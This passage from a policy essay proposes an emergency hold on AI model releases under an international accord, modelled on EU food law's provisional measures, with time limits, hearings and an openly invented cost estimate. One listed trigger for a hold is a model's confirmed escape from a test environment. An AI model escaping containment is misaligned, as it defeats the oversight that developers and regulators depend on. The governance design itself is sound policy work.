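Many urgent steps need no joint decision. A company can stop its own model at any time, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face incident, and a warning under Rule 1 can go out within hours. A joint emergency limit is useful mainly when a developer disputes that its model is dangerous and intends to release it.

EU food law offers a model for such a limit. Article 7 of the general food law regulation allows provisional measures when an assessment finds possible harm but the science remains uncertain. The measures must restrict trade no more than necessary, and the authorities must review them within a reasonable time. The accord could adapt this as follows:

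- The panel's chair may hold back a model for 14 days, but only on grounds published in advance, such as a confirmed escape from a test environment.
- The developer receives written reasons within two days and a hearing within seven.
- The hold ends automatically unless the full panel confirms it, and the panel can extend it only once, for another 14 days.
- Other signatories can submit evidence but have no vote and do not learn the planned release date.

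The last condition matters because a company could easily delay a rival by accusing it just before a launch. Even an unjustified hold would do limited harm, however. If a 90-day delay cost €6 billion, as in the invented figures, a 14-day hold would cost users about €0.9 billion, and less if only some of them used the model.

The emergency limit would be easier to defend if the panel rarely used it. If the panel needed it every few months, the ordinary threshold would probably be missing dangerous models, and the panel should bring forward its next review instead of continuing to rely on the emergency limit.
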